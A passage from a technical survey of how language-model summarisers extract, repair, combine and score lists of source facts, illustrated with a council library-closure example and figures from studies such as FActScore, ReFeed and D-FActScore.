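After scoring, FRAME groups the facts by label and relevance and has a model look for overlaps within each group. It merges overlapping facts, combines their contexts and keeps the highest score. Grouping reduces the number of comparisons, but if the judge labels one version of a fact as a decision and another as context, they end up in different groups and both stay in the list.

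Crucible, the system described in *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026), reverses the order by merging nuggets before ranking them. It writes reports from many retrieved documents, and its nuggets are questions with answers. A language model looks for nuggets that paraphrase one another, and the system merges the most likely matches until it reaches a chosen number. It then ranks the remaining nuggets with a classifier that uses 19 features, such as how well a nugget fits the user's request and how easy it is to read. The ranking also depends on how many paraphrases went into each nugget. The top 20 form the nugget bank, which determines what the system looks for in the documents and what goes into the report.

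Counting paraphrases is useful with many documents, because a point that several of them make is probably important. It is less useful for a single news item, which mentions most things only once. Comparing every nugget with every other also takes a lot of computation, and Dietz and colleagues name it as one of the most demanding steps. Questions are a convenient way to merge facts that disagree. For example, "How much would closing the library save?" can have both Ray's estimate and the librarian's objection under it.

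Crucible can also check whether each sentence it selects is supported by the passage it cites and covers its nugget. This check raised the share of citations that supported their sentences from 59.5% to 93.2%, while the share of important points covered, judged against a list prepared by people, fell from 58.4% to 56.2%. The check uses prompts from the same software that scored the reports, and Dietz and colleagues warn that the high citation score may come partly from this overlap. When they inspected the output by hand, they concluded that the original citations had not really been wrong, and that the check mainly favoured sentences whose support was easier to see.

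### Repairing a draft instead of a list

Many systems skip the source fact list. They write a summary, then check and revise it, often after splitting it into facts. This takes less work when the source is long and the summary short, because there are fewer facts to check. But a draft contains only the information selected for it, so finding omissions requires going back to the whole source.

Three well-known methods date from 2023, when models were much weaker, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. *SummIt* (Zhang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) used ChatGPT as both writer and evaluator. In each round, the evaluator could return instructions to add, remove or rephrase information, shorten the summary, or leave it unchanged. The loop ended when the evaluator returned no more changes or after a maximum number of rounds. On one set of news articles, people chose the refined summary as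 a favourite 52% of the time and ChatGPT's original 34%, though they rated the refined summaries slightly less concise.

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for having a model check its own draft. The model drafts an answer, plans questions that would test its claims, answers each question separately, and revises the draft wherever the answers conflict with it. It answers the questions without access to the draft, because a model that can see its earlier mistake tends to repeat it.

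Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this on biographies that an open model, Llama 65B, wrote from memory. The share of facts that Wikipedia supported rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these figures shows roughly that the number of wrong facts per biography fell by half, from about seven to three or four, while the number of correct facts fell by less than one.

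Elicit's *Factored Verification* applies a similar approach to summaries of academic papers, drawing on Ought's idea of breaking reasoning into small tasks. A model checks each claim in a summary separately. The system collects the false claims and the reasons for rejecting them into one critique, then asks the model to revise the summary. If the checks find no errors, the summary stays unchanged.

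These critiques reduced hallucinations by 35% on average across ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2. GPT-4's average fell from 0.84 to 0.46 hallucinations per summary. But when Elicit asked GPT-4 to criticise and revise its own summary, hallucinations rose by 37%. The counts are rough because GPT-4 overestimated the number of hallucinations by about 50% in a small sample that people checked. Even so, the results suggest that checking one claim at a time was much safer than asking for general improvements.

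More recent work has treated missing content as a separate problem. *uMedSum* (Nagar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repairs medical summaries in two stages. First, a small entailment model estimates whether the source supports each sentence of the draft. The system keeps clearly supported sentences, removes clearly unsupported ones, and splits uncertain ones into atomic facts to check again. Second, it looks for important source sentences that do not resemble any key phrase in the summary, and copies them in where they fit most naturally. Copying avoids the risk that a model will invent something while filling a gap.

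Two orthopaedic surgeons compared uMedSum's summaries with those of the best earlier method. They had no preference in straightforward cases. In cases with hallucinations or missing information, they preferred uMedSum 46% of the time and the older method 8% of the time, and judged both inadequate 23% of the time. These percentages would fit as few as 13 cases. uMedSum also used a better method to draft its summaries, so the surgeons' preference cannot be due to the repairs alone.

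An example from Nagar and colleagues shows how the two stages can fail together. A radiology report noted a small pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung), but the draft summary stated "No pneumothorax". The entailment model rated this as a contradiction with 99.9% confidence, and the system removed it. The system also removed two other unsupported sentences, which left only "Left basilar atelectasis", a partial collapse at the base of the left lung. The second stage found no key phrases in such a short summary to compare with the source, so it added nothing, and the final summary didn't mention the pneumothorax at all. The researchers suggest adding more information whenever the first stage has removed a lot.

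Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ReFeed*, measured how repairing one aspect of a summary affects the others. An automatic evaluator identified unfaithful sentences, missing key facts and sentences without important content. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then revised the summary using some or all of this feedback. In the table, faithfulness is the share of sentences without factual errors, completeness is the share of key facts included, and conciseness is the share of sentences that contain key facts:

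| Repair | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 46.4% | 76.4% |
| Feedback on faithfulness only | 80.7% | 45.9% | 80.4% |
| Feedback on completeness only | 80.4% | 62.0% | 79.0% |
| Feedback on conciseness only | 76.7% | 44.2% | 86.3% |
| ReFeed, with all three | 82.7% | 60.0% | 83.4% |

Feedback on completeness was the most useful single kind, and it raised all three scores. Two earlier methods that correct only faithfulness reduced completeness by about three points, probably because deleting a sentence is an easy way to remove an error. ReFeed did best overall. Yun and colleagues trained its model on examples in which a larger model questioned the feedback and reconsidered edits that improved one aspect but worsened another. But even ReFeed's summaries lacked 40% of the key facts, which again shows how hard it is to add missing facts.

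### When the loop should stop

A system can combine these repairs in a loop. Here is a simple version for a source fact list:

```
facts = extract facts from the source
repeat at most 3 times:
    for each fact in the list:
        find the passages of the source that bear on it
        if they support it and no condition or speaker is missing:
            keep it
        else if they support a corrected or vaguer version:
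            replace it with that version
        else:
            delete it
    for each section of the source:
        find important facts that are not in the list
        add those that the source supports
    if this round changed nothing: stop
merge overlapping facts and check the merged versions
score the facts for importance and keep the highest
```

The question about conditions and speakers is included because an ordinary entailment check would pass fact 1 in the library list without the donor and fact 5 without Ray. The loop merges and ranks facts only at the end, so that it does not discard a fact before another one makes its importance clear.

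The number of rounds needs a limit because a model can nearly always suggest another change. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the writer followed the evaluator's instructions in about 90% of edits, but people judged only 50% to 60% of the edits to be improvements after two or more rounds. That share fell over successive rounds, while the evaluator continued to request changes. Kirstein and colleagues found that one revision of the draft was enough for FRAME.

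FRAME's rule for revising a draft is more explicit. A reviewing model gives one point for each error, and the system revises the draft if the total exceeds four or if any category exceeds its limit: four for departures from the outline, three for factual errors, two for missing information and one for formatting. A fixed rule like this prevents endless polishing, but this one is lenient, since a draft with three factual errors and no other faults would pass. For legal or medical summaries, one factual error should trigger a revision.

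Stopping when a round changes nothing has a weakness too, because such a round shows only that the checker found nothing more to repair. If the same model extracts, checks and revises the facts, it may misread a passage the same way each time. The loop then ends quickly and leaves the mistake in place.

Hiding the draft from the model helps with this. When Dhuliawala and colleagues had the model plan and answer its checking questions in a single prompt, with the draft in view, 60.8% of the facts in its biographies were supported. Answering each question separately, without the draft, raised this to 63.7%, and adding a step that compared the answers with the draft raised it to 71.4%. Open questions also worked better than yes/no questions, because the model tended to agree with whatever the latter suggested. For the library list, "What would closing the library save, and according to whom?"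 is a better question than "Will closing the library save £180,000 a year?"

The checker can also be a different kind of model. Nagar and colleagues found that a small model trained for entailment removed hallucinations better than having the language model reflect on its own summary. A different model is less likely to repeat the language model's mistakes, though both can still miss the same errors.

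Bad feedback can also introduce errors into correct text. Yun and colleagues tested this by replacing the model that produced the feedback with a weaker one. Faithfulness after revision fell from 83.3% to 80.1% for an ordinary model that received all the feedback at once, and from 84.6% to 82.7% for ReFeed, a model trained to check feedback for errors. Jeong and colleagues use a simpler safeguard, which is to edit only the facts that failed a check.

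There is also a trade-off between completeness and conciseness. Yun and colleagues tested a system that handled the three kinds of feedback one after another. When it handled completeness last, the summaries contained 63.2% of the key facts and scored 83.9% on conciseness. When it handled conciseness last, they contained 55.3% of the key facts and scored 85.1% on conciseness. The final step undid part of the earlier work, so ending on conciseness raised conciseness by about one point but lowered completeness by eight. Ending on completeness therefore seems better unless the length limit is strict. A source fact list makes this trade-off easier to manage, because the list can be as long as necessary and the system doesn't have to cut anything until it selects facts for the summary.

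A refinement loop can also raise its own evaluator's score without improving the summary. Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT relation triples from the articles, which raised its result on one automatic test of faithfulness from 28 to 52 out of 100. When they added the loop, that result fell to 47 and the score on a second faithfulness test dropped slightly, even though the evaluator's score rose from 3.85 to 4.95 out of 5.

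Tests by Goren and colleagues suggest that revision still calls for caution, even with stronger models. The tests compared their method with several other revision methods at equal amounts of retained information. When a model revised its whole answer once, its error rate was 11 percentage points higher than with their method for biographies and 4 points higher for open questions. With two rounds of revision, the gaps grew to 20 and 18 points. For Chain-of-Verification, they were 16 and 21 points. The models had no source to consult, so a loop that checks a summary against its source should do better. But the results give little reason to expect that more rounds of general self-revision will make a text more accurate.

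## How is the summary written from the list?

Once the library list is correct and complete, a model has to turn its six statements into readable prose. It must order the facts, combine them into sentences and add connecting words. Any of these steps can introduce an error.

### Facts-only or facts-plus-source writing

The main decision is what the writing model can see. If d is the source, F the selected facts and M the model, facts-only writing is

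summary = M(F)

and facts-plus-source writing is

summary = M(d, F)

In facts-only writing, the source can influence the summary only through the list. Anything in the summary that is not in the list must have come from the model's training or a guess. This makes errors easier to trace. If the summary includes the library's closure in June but omits the condition about the donor, checking fact 3 shows whether the condition was lost in extraction or in writing. The drawback is that the writing step cannot recover details lost in extraction, such as whose figure the librarian disputed.

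If the writer could see the source, it could look up such details. But it could also ignore the list and write the same summary it would have written without one, and the reader could not tell whether it had used the list.

In *TriSum*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) train a small model that can use the document as well as the list when it writes the summary. The model first names the document's main topics, then lists relation triples, and then writes the summary. They express the last step as p(S | D, A, T), the probability of a summary S given the document D, the topics A and the triples T. GPT-3.5 produced the topics and triples in the training examples after being given the human-written summaries. Jiang and colleagues present the triples as an insight into how the model summarises. However, GPT-3.5 fitted its triples to an existing summary, and the small model always has the document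 to write from, so the small model's triples may match its summary without having influenced it.

Writing only from the facts can also fail, because a language model may draw on its own knowledge. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) uses prompts meant to prevent this. Under one, the model must use only the facts provided and return nothing if there are none, presumably because it would otherwise answer from memory. Under another, the model is warned that some facts may seem unrelated and must not add information or reasoning to connect them.

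*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often merging goes wrong. The researchers had a small model, Llama-3-8B, merge claims into biographies. If the splitting and merging had worked perfectly, every statement would have been true. In fact, 94.4% were true when the claims came from one model and 92.7% when they came from another. The researchers examined 20 biographies with errors and traced five of them to the merging. If that share held throughout, merging would account for one or two false statements in every hundred. That is a low rate for such a small model, and current models probably do better. Merging can also lose facts, and the researchers rejected two older models because they tended to leave claims out.

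### Writing the whole summary at once

*Extract, Select and Rewrite* (Guan and Padmakumar, 2023) uses a simple facts-only design to condense each short news item into one sentence. Existing software extracts relation triples, and a filter removes near-duplicates, which make up about 60% of the triples. A classifier compares each remaining triple with the source to select those that belong in the summary. A rewriting model then turns the selected triples into a sentence without seeing the source.

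One item reported that a stray bullet had killed a UN soldier in Bosnia and that the authorities were calling it an accident. The classifier kept two triples, (an UN soldier; be killed by; a stray bullet) and (UN soldier; is in; Bosnia). The rewriter turned these into "An UN soldier in Bosnia killed by stray bullet". A reader can easily check this against two triples and a very short source. In a longer summary, the system would have to record which triples went into each sentence.

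A rewriter can garble correct triples. In another item, an aide said that the Zairean president, Mobutu Sese Seko, would stay at his French Riviera residence until at least the middle of the week. A rewriter trained on news turned the triples into a fluent and accurate sentence. One trained on Reddit posts wrote that Mobutu would stay at "his French Riviera president residence", which attached the title to the house instead of the man. The triples had already lost the aide and the words "at least", so neither rewriter could recover them. The Reddit-trained rewriter added "it's said", probably as a matter of style, since the triples mentioned no speaker.

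Guan and Padmakumar train the rewriter on ordinary texts paired with the triples extracted from them. Training data is plentiful because nobody has to write summaries. But a text usually contains details that its triples leave out, so the rewriter may learn to invent details. Cho and colleagues saw the same risk with RTSUM.

FRAME produces longer summaries from its outline, which has an overview, key decisions, main discussion points and next steps. The writing model receives the outline and the facts that match each point, with their contexts, but not the transcript. It works through the points in order, using the highest-scoring facts first and adding others if there is room. It must skip any point without a matching fact and may connect ideas only where the facts explicitly support the connection.

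A final editing step works against that last rule. The editing model's instructions are to write smooth transitions and "clear relationships among facts" without adding new information. But it receives only the draft, not the list of facts, so it cannot check which relationships are real.

The outline prompt creates a similar problem because it requires the rationale and expected impact of each decision, even if nobody at the meeting mentioned them. In one draft that Kirstein and colleagues published, 14 of the 16 sentences include a purpose, such as "to ensure data accuracy" or "to optimize data storage". The models probably added several of these purposes, since people rarely explain themselves so consistently, though some may come from the meeting.

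The editor cut this draft from 313 words to 192. Kirstein and colleagues conclude that the edited version kept all the key decisions and action items. This is broadly true, but some details changed. One participant had planned to finish and verify an archive by the end of the day, and the edited version leaves out the deadline. Another participant needed to delete some old data, which the editor changed to "will delete". The edited version also no longer credits a professor with the idea of using sensitivity analyses and a decision tree.

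FRAME keeps little of the link between a summary sentence and its source. The system could record which facts belong to each outline point, but the summary is plain paragraphs without references, and the editor can merge sentences from different points. The facts also don't record where in the transcript they came from. A reader can compare the whole summary with the 20 or so facts selected for it, but has to search the transcript for the evidence.

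### Writing one sentence at a time

To keep a closer link, a system can decide which facts belong in each sentence before it writes any of them. Łajewska and Balog (2025), in *GINGER*, do this for a task close to summarising, answering a question from several retrieved passages. The process has five steps:

1. A model copies each passage and puts tags around the excerpts that help answer the question. These excerpts are the nuggets.
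2. Topic-modelling software groups nuggets about the same aspect of the question into clusters, which brings repeated information together.
3. A ranking model compares the clusters in pairs and puts the most relevant first.
4. A language model turns each of the top clusters into one sentence of about 35 words. It sees neither the other clusters nor the full passages.
5. Another call rephrases the combined sentences so that they read smoothly.

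After the fourth step, each sentence is easy to trace to its sources because it comes from one cluster, and each nugget in that cluster consists of exact words from a known passage. The fifth step, rephrasing, makes tracing harder. *UiS-IAI@LiveRAG* (Łajewska, Kostric and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the system and includes its prompts. The rephrasing model receives the question and the draft but not the nuggets. The prompt prohibits changing or adding information, but the model can still merge or reorder sentences, and the system does not record where each part went. To restore the references, somebody would have to match the new sentences with the old ones.

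Łajewska and Balog write that their pipeline guarantees grounding in specific facts. The later paper claims only that the design "inherently promotes" grounding, which is more accurate, because an instruction to a language model cannot guarantee it. Łajewska and Balog also conclude that rephrasing does not sacrifice grounding. They tested this on answers written from five passages and scored the share of essential points that each answer contained. The score was 0.377 with rephrasing and 0.362 without. This is weak evidence about grounding, because the score measures coverage and an invented cause would not lower it.

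Writing every sentence separately has another drawback. If Ray's estimate and the librarian's objection end up in different clusters, the model that writes about the estimate will not be given the objection, and the rephrasing model will have to infer the connection from the two finished sentences.

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reduce this problem by showing the writer the sentences it has already produced. A model first copies the important spans from the source documents, and ordinary software checks the copies against the source, as in Guan's CAMS. Next, a model groups the spans into clusters, one for each planned sentence, and puts the clusters in order. Finally, a model writes the sentences one by one. Given the sentences s₁ to sᵢ and the next cluster Cᵢ₊₁, it aims for the next sentence that maximises

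p(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁, …, sᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁)

Each summary sentence cites the spans in its cluster. For the library item, the first cluster might contain the span about the vote, and the second Ray's estimate and "the head librarian disputed the figure". The second summary sentence would then cite both sides of the disagreement.

Showing the model the earlier sentences helps. Slobodkin and colleagues had it write from the same plans with and without them, and compared 113 sentences. About 30% were more cohesive when the model could see the earlier text. Most of the improvement came from clearer references to people and things already mentioned, and the rest from better connecting words.

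The formula describes facts-only writing because it includes the cluster and the earlier sentences but not the source. The researchers trained one version that works this way. Another version prompts a large model and generally writes better. That model is given the source documents with the spans highlighted, so this is facts-plus-source writing, even though the prompt tells the model to cover all the highlighted content and nothing else.

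The model does not always keep to the selected facts. Annotators checked a variant that groups the spans, writes the sentences and polishes the result in one call. They judged that the highlights fully supported about 80% of its summary sentences. Of 109 sentences without full support, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the highlight or in the one next to it. A reader who follows the citation will probably find these details nearby, so the additions are fairly harmless, and the summary is still much easier to audit than one with no citations.

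The single-call variant also left 1.5% of its summary sentences without a citation, while the version that writes sentence by sentence gave every sentence at least one. Of the four designs, the sentence-by-sentence version links the summary most strongly to the source, because each finished sentence points to exact source words and no later step rewrites it. The link shows which words the writer was supposed to use, but the sentence can still misrepresent them.

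### When true facts make a false summary

Suppose that a model writes this draft from the six correct library facts:

> The council voted 7-2 to close the library in June unless a donor is found, because Councillor Ray said closure would save £180,000 a year.

It reads well, and most of it is correct. Here is where each part comes from:

| Claim in the draft | Origin |
|---|---|
| The council voted to close the library unless a donor is found. | Fact 1 |
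| The vote was 7-2. | Fact 2 |
| The library will close in June unless a donor is found. | Fact 3 |
| Councillor Ray said closure would save £180,000 a year. | Fact 4 |
| The council voted for closure because of what Ray said. | No fact |

The "because" isn't in any fact on the list, and the news item gives no reason for the vote either. The councillors may have had other motives, and Ray may have spoken after the vote. The draft also leaves out the librarian's objection, so the reader gets a made-up reason for the decision without learning that the figure behind it is disputed.

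Citations alone would not expose this error. If a system like Attribute First put the vote and the estimate in the same cluster, the sentence would correctly cite the exact words for both. A reader would have to notice that neither passage connects the vote to the estimate. FRAME's outline prompt would make the error more likely, since it calls for a rationale for every decision and Ray's estimate is the most obvious candidate on the list.

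True facts can also combine into a false text when a model merges people who share a name. Chiang and Lee (2024) measured this in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia, and asked language models to write a biography for each name from five retrieved passages. For "Dick Hanley", Llama-2-13b-chat described one man, born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man known for American football. FActScore, a common measure of accuracy, gives this biography 100% because it checks each fact separately, and Wikipedia supports each fact for one Dick Hanley or the other.

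Chiang and Lee therefore propose a stricter measure, D-FActScore. It first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the whole group against that page alone. Annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | Facts checked separately | Facts checked by person | People a reader would identify | People actually described |
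|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The last two columns are averages per text. Each of Llama's texts appeared to describe one person but contained facts about 1.7 people on average, which explains the drop of 16 points. Llama scored higher than Tulu on the first measure but lower on the second. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, while Tulu copied less but was better at telling people apart. Staying close to the source's wording is therefore not enough to prevent a summary from combining facts wrongly.

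These models date from 2023, and the researchers chose difficult names, so the percentages probably overstate the problem for current systems. The models also wrote from passages rather than a fact list, which could make the problem better or worse. The passages had titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", which gave the models a way to distinguish the two men. An extractor that reduced this to "Dick Hanley was born in 1936" would remove that clue, and a model writing only from the facts could hardly avoid the mistake. "The swimmer Dick Hanley was born in 1936" would prevent it. This is a good reason to identify people fully during decontextualisation, even when the name seems sufficient.

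D-FActScore would not detect the invented cause in the library draft, because all the draft's facts are about the same library and the same vote. Chiang and Lee acknowledge this gap with the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but one does not cause the other. Chiang and Lee did not measure such errors and knew of no earlier work that had.

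The library facts could go wrong in other ways too:

| Error | Possible sentence | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | "After a petition gathered 2,400 signatures, the council voted to close the library." | No fact gives the date of the petition. |
| Merged events | "At the council's vote on 3 March, the head librarian disputed Ray's figure." | No fact places the dispute at the vote. |
| Lost contrast | "The council voted 7-2 to close the library, with 2,400 signatures on a petition." | The petition opposed closure, but the sentence suggests that it supported the council. |

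A system that arranges facts by theme, as FRAME does, is more likely to put them in the wrong order. A thematic summary is usually more useful than one that follows a meeting minute by minute, but the order can matter. If a team agreed on a plan and abandoned it an hour later, a writer given those facts in reverse could report the plan as the final decision. Storing each fact's position in the source would add almost no overhead and would let the writer check which came first.

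The best way to keep causes and contrasts accurate is to include the connection in the fact itself. The library list already does this for the donor condition, the librarian's objection and the petition. If the news item had included a reason for the vote, that would belong on the list too. The writer could then use words such as "because", "after" and "despite" only when a fact contains the connection.

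A checker can look for these words in the draft and check whether a fact on the list justifies each one. This would catch the false "because" in the library draft, but not every implied connection. Replacing "because" with a full stop would remove the claim that Ray's estimate caused the vote, but some readers would still infer it from seeing the two statements side by side. Adding that the head librarian disputed the figure would make that inference less tempting and restore a fact the draft should have included.

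## How is a summary scored fact by fact, and how far can the score be trusted?

The library draft invents a reason for the council's vote and leaves out the librarian's objection and the petition. Fact-by-fact scoring measures these two kinds of fault separately. A model splits the finished summary into claims and checks each one against the source. It then checks whether the summary includes the source's important facts.

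The claims used for scoring are separate from the source fact list, though the two are easy to confuse because both contain short statements and the same model may produce both. The writer works from the source fact list to produce the summary. The scoring list comes from the finished summary, so an evaluator can make one for any summary, including one that a model generated directly. An evaluator who reused the source fact list for scoring would miss claims added in the summary, such as the "because" in the library draft. It is not among the six source facts, so only splitting the draft itself can reveal it.

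### Precision and recall

The two basic measures are:

fact precision = (summary facts that the source supports) / (all facts in the summary)

fact recall = (important source facts that the summary contains) / (all important source facts)

The library draft makes five claims, and the source supports all of them except the one about the council's motive, so its precision is 4/5, or 0.8. It covers four of the six source facts, so its recall is 4/6, or about 0.67. Counting fact 1 as covered is a judgment, because the draft omits its date. A strict evaluator would count that fact as missing, which would lower recall to 3/6, or 0.5.

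Precision means little without recall, because a summary containing only "The council's vote was 7-2" would have a precision of 1.0 but a recall of 0.17.

Precision also depends on how the model splits the draft:

| What the splitting model does | Supported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the five claims correctly | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| Drops the causal link | 4 of 4 | 1.0 |
| Drops "Councillor Ray said" | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
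| Keeps the whole sentence as one claim | 0 of 1 | 0 |

The draft is identical in every row. Dropping the causal link is the most worrying case, because the draft then gets a perfect score even though its worst error remains. Dropping Ray's name instead lowers the score because of a claim that isn't in the draft.

### The main scoring methods

The best-known methods date from 2023 and 2024. Their published accuracy figures describe models that are now obsolete, but evaluators still use the designs.

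In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) measured fact precision in biographies, using Wikipedia as the source. They scored facts instead of sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They assumed that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions are reasonable for biographies but fit the library item less well, because the donor condition matters more than the exact vote count. The automatic version estimated a model's overall score with an error of less than 2%, but mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall score.

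*ACUEval* (Wan, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to summaries. A language model splits the summary into facts without seeing the source, then judges whether the source is consistent with each fact. Each fact's score is the probability that the model assigns to answering "Yes", and the summary's score is the average. On news summaries written by language models, the paper reports a balanced accuracy of 89.5% on one dataset and 78.4% on another, about three points above the next-best method on each. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing scores 50%.

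An average can hide one serious error among many correct facts. *FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the whole summary the score of its worst-supported fact. An entailment model compares each fact with every sentence of the source and keeps the best match. If no single sentence supports the fact, the model compares it with groups of up to three neighbouring sentences.

With this rule, one bad fact from the splitting model can ruin the score of a good summary. Yang and colleagues found that a model splitting a sentence about the size of a mass in the sea had produced the "fact" that "The mass is a noun", which no news article would support. FIZZ therefore removes any fact that the summary itself does not entail. This filter raised average balanced accuracy on two sets of news summaries from 67.4% to 71.0%, but it improved results on only one set and made them slightly worse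 on the other.

None of these three methods measures recall. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) measures it using a list of key facts. People write the list if possible; otherwise, a model extracts it from a human-written reference summary. A language model matches each key fact to the summary sentences that contain it. This matching and a separate check of each sentence for errors give the faithfulness, completeness and conciseness scores that Yun and colleagues used for ReFeed.

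For example, a three-sentence summary of an article about cheap holidays in Bulgaria scores 33% for faithfulness because only one sentence is free of errors. It scores 75% for completeness because it covers three of the four key facts, and about 67% for conciseness because two of its three sentences contain a key fact.

If every step worked perfectly, the four methods would still give the library draft very different scores:

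| Method | How it combines the checks | Score for the library draft |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Share of supported facts | 0.8 |
| ACUEval | Average probability of support | About 0.8 |
| FIZZ | Lowest score of any fact | Near 0 |
| FineSurE, faithfulness | Share of sentences without errors | 0, because the only sentence has an error |
| FineSurE, completeness | Share of key facts covered | 0.67 |

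A low FIZZ score is a useful warning that a summary needs correcting. An average of the fact scores is better for comparing systems, since it distinguishes a summary with one error from a summary with ten.

False links between statements are hard to detect even without splitting the summary into facts. When Song and colleagues had GPT-4 name the type of error in each faulty sentence, it was right 42% of the time overall but only 19% of the time for false links, where guessing would give 14%.

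FIZZ's filter removes facts that the splitting model invented, but it cannot restore a connection that the model dropped. Two methods address this. *VeriFact* (2025) uses a model to search for missing relations, such as causes, conditions and contrasts, and check whether any extracted fact captures them. *DecMetrics* (2025) merges the extracted claims and estimates whether together they entail the original text. Both should detect the loss in the library draft, because the four supported claims do not entail that Ray's estimate led to the vote.

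### How often the steps go wrong

Recent checks suggest that models usually split text well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers examined 410 claims from 15 model answers. One misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense on their own. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a way of scoring answers about animal medicine, reports problems in 11 of 120 splits. When the researchers corrected these by hand, the affected scores changed by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 across all 120 splits.

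Small average effects can still matter for a particular summary, and some methods make the same mistake repeatedly. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), three annotators compared splits without knowing which method had produced them. FActScore's splits were complete but so repetitive that their uniqueness rating was close to zero. Repetition gives some facts extra weight, so a single error may count several times. To avoid this, TriQua, the system of triples with qualifiers from Liu and colleagues, counts repeated parts only once.

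*CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example of lost attribution. The original claim was that a Facebook post said a series of photos came from the 1918 flu pandemic. FActScore's method split this into two claims with a weaker link to the post. This is the same kind of mistake as dropping "Councillor Ray said". A checker might then reject a summary that reported the post correctly.

Checking the claims is harder than producing them. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) compared six checkers on five datasets, mostly of summaries. A small model trained for this task did best, with an average balanced accuracy of 76.1%. The paper's own system scored 74.6%, and GPT-4o scored 72.6%. The paper's system splits summaries into whole clauses to preserve their meaning and uses a separate procedure for claims that require inference. Treating every claim as a direct statement from the source instead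 lowered its accuracy to 67.2%. Current models may well do better, but claims that need inference will probably remain the difficult ones.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed recent study of these errors, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. They tested five ways of training models to be more accurate, then examined the scoring itself. Their main tool, VeriScore, extracts the verifiable claims from an answer and checks them against web search results. When they ran it twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

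Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand, and VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%. Where both researchers agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. At these rates, if VeriScore accepted 60 of a text's 100 claims, about 72 would actually be supported. Rejected claims therefore need rechecking more than accepted ones do.

Choices that seem minor had large effects on the scores:

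- One trained model often gave such short answers that they contained no claims. Its precision on general questions was 0.10 if those answers counted as zero and 0.78 if the researchers left them out.
- Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points for models that wrote at length. It also changed their ranking.
- Removing claims that were true but irrelevant lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for these models. The real drop is probably smaller, because the filter was right about only 55% of the claims it removed.

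Irrelevant claims also expose a weakness in a common substitute for recall. VeriScore and some similar methods do not look for particular facts. They count the supported claims, S, and divide by a target number, K:

recall at K = min(1, S/K)

With a target of six, any six true statements about the library would earn full recall, even if none mentioned the vote. Scoring against a list of key facts, as FineSurE does, avoids this problem.

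Amatya and colleagues scored answers that models wrote from memory. The choice of evidence should matter less for summaries, which have a definite source, but random variation in how text is split into facts affects them too. Automatic scores can also correlate highly with human scores and still have sizeable errors in individual cases. In the TriQua experiments by Liu and colleagues, the correlations were high, but the automatic score for a biography differed from the human score by 8 to 10 points on average with most of the methods and models tested, so a difference of five points between two individual summaries could easily be noise.

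Splitting a summary into facts still seems better than asking a model for one overall score. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, took correct answers to questions and added errors in four stages, so a good metric should give a lower score at each stage. In one answer about American independence, the date first changed from July 4, 1776 to August 5, 1776, then to August 5, 1781. By the last stage, the answer said the colonies had escaped Spanish rule. Methods that split answers into claims reflected the growing errors better than LLM judges that graded the whole answer. The experiments, which date from 2025, tested answers to questions, so they are only indirect evidence about summaries.

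### Information from outside the source

Fact-by-fact scores can also mislead even when every scoring step works, because a summary may contain correct information that is not in the source. Two 2026 studies show how much this can matter.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* compares human and model summaries, partly on factual accuracy. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy with four checkers, including FActScore and VeriScore, all running on GPT-5.4. The source texts were Chinese novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded talks and EU laws. When the checkers could use both the source and the web, human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than model summaries on average.

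The researchers then repeated the test with only the source as evidence. Human summaries still led by 0.063 to 0.065 on four of the five datasets, but on the scientific papers they scored 0.689, below the five models' average of 0.741. These summaries were for general readers, and the human writers had often added background that was not in the paper. With the web as additional evidence, the human score recovered.

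The right result depends on the question being asked. The models' summaries of scientific papers were more faithful to the source, but the human summaries may have been as accurate and more helpful. To test whether fact lists improve faithfulness, an evaluator should check claims against the source alone, but should not treat every unsupported claim as false.

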